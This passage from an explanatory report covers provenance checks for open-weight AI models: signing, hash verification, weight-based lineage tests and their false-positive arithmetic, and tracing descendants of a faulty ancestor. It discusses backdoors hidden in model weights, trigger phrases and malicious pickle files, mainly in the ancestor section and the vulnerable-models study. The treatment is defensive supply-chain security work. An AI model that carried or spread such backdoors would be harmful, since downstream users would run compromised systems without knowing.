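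An organisation can also take a converted copy from a company that signs what it redistributes. NVIDIA says it signs each model in its NIM microservices, which package models for deployment, and audits the code and weights before release. The buyer saves work but has to trust that NVIDIA's copy is faithful. This option would not help Marram, since a large redistributor is unlikely to package a small firm's tenancy model.

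### What a positive descent test is worth

Marram tested a single pair of models, and Pellworth had already named the parent. A positive result is much weaker evidence when someone screens thousands of models with no claimed parent.

Suppose a tester compares 10,000 pairs, of which 5% are related. The test finds 85% of the related pairs and wrongly flags 5% of the unrelated ones. That gives 425 correct flags among the 500 related pairs and 475 false ones among the 9,500 unrelated pairs. All figures in this calculation are illustrative.

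| | 5% of unrelated pairs flagged | 0.1% of unrelated pairs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Correct flags | 425 | 425 |
| False flags | 475 | 9.5 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 47% | 98% |

In general, the chance that a flagged pair is related is

br / (br + (1 − b)f)

where b is the share of pairs that are related, r the share of related pairs that the test finds, and f the share of unrelated pairs that it wrongly flags. Pellworth's statement raises b. If nine in ten such statements are true, a positive result from the weaker test is right 99.4% of the time.

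Scanning a whole hub has the opposite effect. Hugging Face has about 2.9 million models, and perhaps 3,000 of them descend from Heron-8B. Even at a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the scan would produce about 2,550 correct flags and 2,900 false ones, so a flag would again be right only 47% of the time. Comparing every model with every other would be far worse, because the same rate applied to about 4.2 trillion pairs would produce about 4.2 billion false flags.

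The scanner can raise the share of correct flags by first discarding models whose size and layout rule them out as descendants. If 50,000 models remain, including all 3,000 descendants, the false flags drop to 47 and about 98% of flags are correct. That assumes the false-positive rate stays the same, but models with the same layout as Heron-8B are the most likely to be falsely flagged. The filter would also discard descendants that someone had pruned to a different shape.

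For 95% of flags to be correct without a filter, the test could wrongly flag only about one in 22,000 unrelated models. Demonstrating that accuracy would take roughly 67,000 unrelated pairs with no errors. Cisco tested its kit on 56 unrelated pairs and had one error.

A second test helps if it fails on different pairs. If it had the same 85% detection rate and 5% false-positive rate, running it on the 900 flagged pairs would leave 361 correct flags and 24 false ones, or 94% correct. Two tests based on the same weights may make the same mistakes, so the improvement could be much smaller.

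*Training Leaves Traces* (2026) presents a score, computed from model weights, that separated fine-tuned, merged, pruned and quantized descendants from independently trained and distilled models in the benchmarks tried. The paper describes the result as a similarity score, not a legal determination, and recommends combining it with metadata, release records and human review. If a model is flagged, the fair next step is to ask its owner about its records. Bin Adil and Aamir consider a false accusation the worst mistake a lineage tool can make, so they accept more missed descendants to reduce false flags.

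### When an ancestor turns out to be faulty

Suppose a researcher finds a backdoor in Heron-8B itself, which Alder Lab signed without knowing the backdoor was there. Alder Lab can delete the repository and publish a warning, but it can't take back copies that people have already downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on open-weight AI, makes the same point about open models generally. Marram would find Heron-8B in its records within a minute. To warn others directly, Alder Lab needs a list of Heron-8B's descendants, and no single search will produce one.

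Searching for the original model's hashes finds exact copies, even renamed ones, but no fine-tuned or quantized models. Searching the base_model field finds only models whose developers filled it in. The text of model cards can reveal more, although in *Auditing a Model-Hub Benchmark* it named the right parent only about half the time. That benchmark included only models with a recorded parent, so the rate is probably lower for models whose developers never declared one.

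Comparing weights can find undeclared descendants among downloadable models, though it can also produce false flags. *Reconstructing LLM Lineage Trees via Fine-Tuning Path Inference* (2026) tries to rebuild a whole family tree, but its method needs partial access to the models' internals and is meant to confirm relations that someone has reported. The test in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory* (2026) needs explicit access to both models. These methods therefore can't trace a version of Heron-8B that a company has fine-tuned and runs privately.

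*Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) measured how far flawed models spread. The researchers started with 16,977 Hugging Face models that the security company Protect AI had flagged by January 2026. The flags covered files that can run code when loaded, hidden changes to a model's architecture, and unsafe operations while it runs, but not poisoned training data. The researchers then searched public code on GitHub, software packages, declared descendants, and Spaces, which are web applications hosted by Hugging Face.

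| Where flagged models appeared | Flagged models involved | Extent |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub code | 3,757 (22.1%) | 21,313 references in 5,040 repositories |
| Repositories that publish packages | 68 (0.4%) | 185 packages |
| Declared fine-tuned descendants | 136 (0.8%) | 419 models |
| Hugging Face Spaces | 657 (3.9%) | 1,239 applications |

A reference in code doesn't prove that anyone runs the model. Hugging Face made the most-referenced flagged model, with 976 mentions, for testing software. The most-referenced model outside testing is a sentiment classifier that the researchers call lxyuan/distilbert-student. It had over 655,000 downloads and appeared in 449 repositories and 82 Spaces. Its 24 declared descendants account for more than half of all descendant downloads in the study.

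Only four of those 24 had moved to the safetensors format. The other 20 kept the older format, and some triggered warnings about pickle files. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that the vulnerability may have spread to them, but this is uncertain because saving a fine-tuned model normally writes a new pickle file from the numbers in memory, so the format can carry over without the original malicious code. A backdoor in the weights may remain after fine-tuning, which starts from those weights. Alder Lab's warning should therefore say whether the fault is in the weights or in another file, such as the tokenizer or chat template.

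The researchers also examined how 1,156 Python files from 817 repositories used flagged models. None of the recurring code patterns included a check of a hash or the model's origin. Where the code tested a condition before loading, it was a practical one, such as whether a copy was already on disk. The researchers then looked for loading steps that a flagged flaw could affect, and 553 of the 554 they found lacked the relevant safeguard or turned it off. Of the 533 that loaded pickle-type files, 272 used functions with no such safeguard, and the other 261 omitted or disabled one that was available.

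The pattern search looked for common structures, so it could have missed checks that only a few projects make. A company might also verify its models in a deployment script outside the code the researchers examined. Even so, the result suggests that few developers would notice a warning on a model's page once its name is in their code. Nguyen and colleagues found no mechanism that alerts developers when a program loads a model with known flaws, although several tools do this for ordinary software packages. They propose machine-readable vulnerability records for models and a warning at download. Several popular libraries fetch models through the same few Hugging Face functions, so a warning there would reach many users.

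The count of 419 descendants is probably much too low, because the researchers relied on the base_model tags that developers declared. One missing tag hides every model below it, even if all the later developers declared theirs. If 40% of developers name their model's immediate parent, a search that follows declared links finds 40% of Heron-8B's children, 16% of its grandchildren and 6% of the next generation.

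Encrypting the weights gives a developer more control. Help Net Security's *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (2026) describes OPAQUE's Weight Custody Manifest, a standard that keeps the weights encrypted until the customer's hardware proves that it meets the developer's conditions. The developer can withdraw access later. An attacker who has extracted a chip's signing key can defeat the check. The standard suits a model that a company supplies to a few customers, but not one like Heron-8B that anyone may download.

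Users of a faulty open model have to protect themselves until a repaired version exists. Microsoft and NVIDIA recommend watching for new variants, repository changes and new vulnerability reports, and using controls that an organisation can update faster than weights, such as input and output filters, access limits and human review. Marram could block a trigger phrase the day it is published, or switch the model off and let its advisers write the answers.

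### What the checks cost, and who should pay for them

The times below are rough estimates for Marram's 16 GB model.

| Check | Cost | What it rules out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm the account and fix the commit | 10 minutes | Look-alike accounts, silent updates | A dishonest publisher |
| Refuse pickle files and bundled code | 10 minutes | The easiest ways to run code on loading | Flaws in the loading software |
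| Verify hashes and a signature | Under an hour | Changes since signing | Faults from before signing |
| Sign the deployed copy | A day to set up | Swaps in Marram's own storage | Theft of the signing identity |
| Compare weights with the stated parent | An hour or two | An invented parent | Small edits, distillation |
| Test behaviour and scan for backdoors | Several days | Common failures, some backdoors | Rare or well-hidden behaviour |
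| Repeat the fine-tuning | Up to 96 processor-hours, plus Pellworth's data and code | Undeclared steps in the fine-tuning | Faults in Heron-8B |

A small firm should always do the first four checks. They take under two days in total and would have stopped the fake OpenAI repository and Mir2k's later update. Comparing weights is worth an hour or two if the parent model affects the licence, or if the firm wants to know which security warnings apply to it. Repeating the fine-tuning would not take much computing time, but Pellworth would have to hand over its data, and a customer as small as Marram has little power to insist.

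A government buyer has more bargaining power, especially before it signs the contract. It can require signed files, a parent model identified by hash, and permission to compare weights, perhaps on the supplier's premises to keep the weights secret. It can also require suppliers to report faults in an ancestor model, so it doesn't have to search for its own affected systems.

A buyer should ask about the exact release as well as the brand. Cisco's *models dont have passports* uses the term "provenance entanglement" for models whose ancestry crosses company or national borders in ways the release label doesn't suggest. Its example is NVIDIA's Nemotron family, in which public documentation shows that some models started from Alibaba's Qwen weights and others from Meta's Llama or NVIDIA's own. A buyer with a rule on foreign components could find out which weights a release started from by reading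 its documentation, without testing the model.

If the documents don't name a parent, the buyer has to choose how sensitive its test should be. An agency that screens hundreds of bids for a banned model may prefer a test that misses very few descendants, even if half of its flags are false. That is reasonable if a flag only leads to a request for training records. If a flag excludes the bidder, the agency needs a much lower false-positive rate, and it should first run the test on models of the same design that are known to be unrelated.
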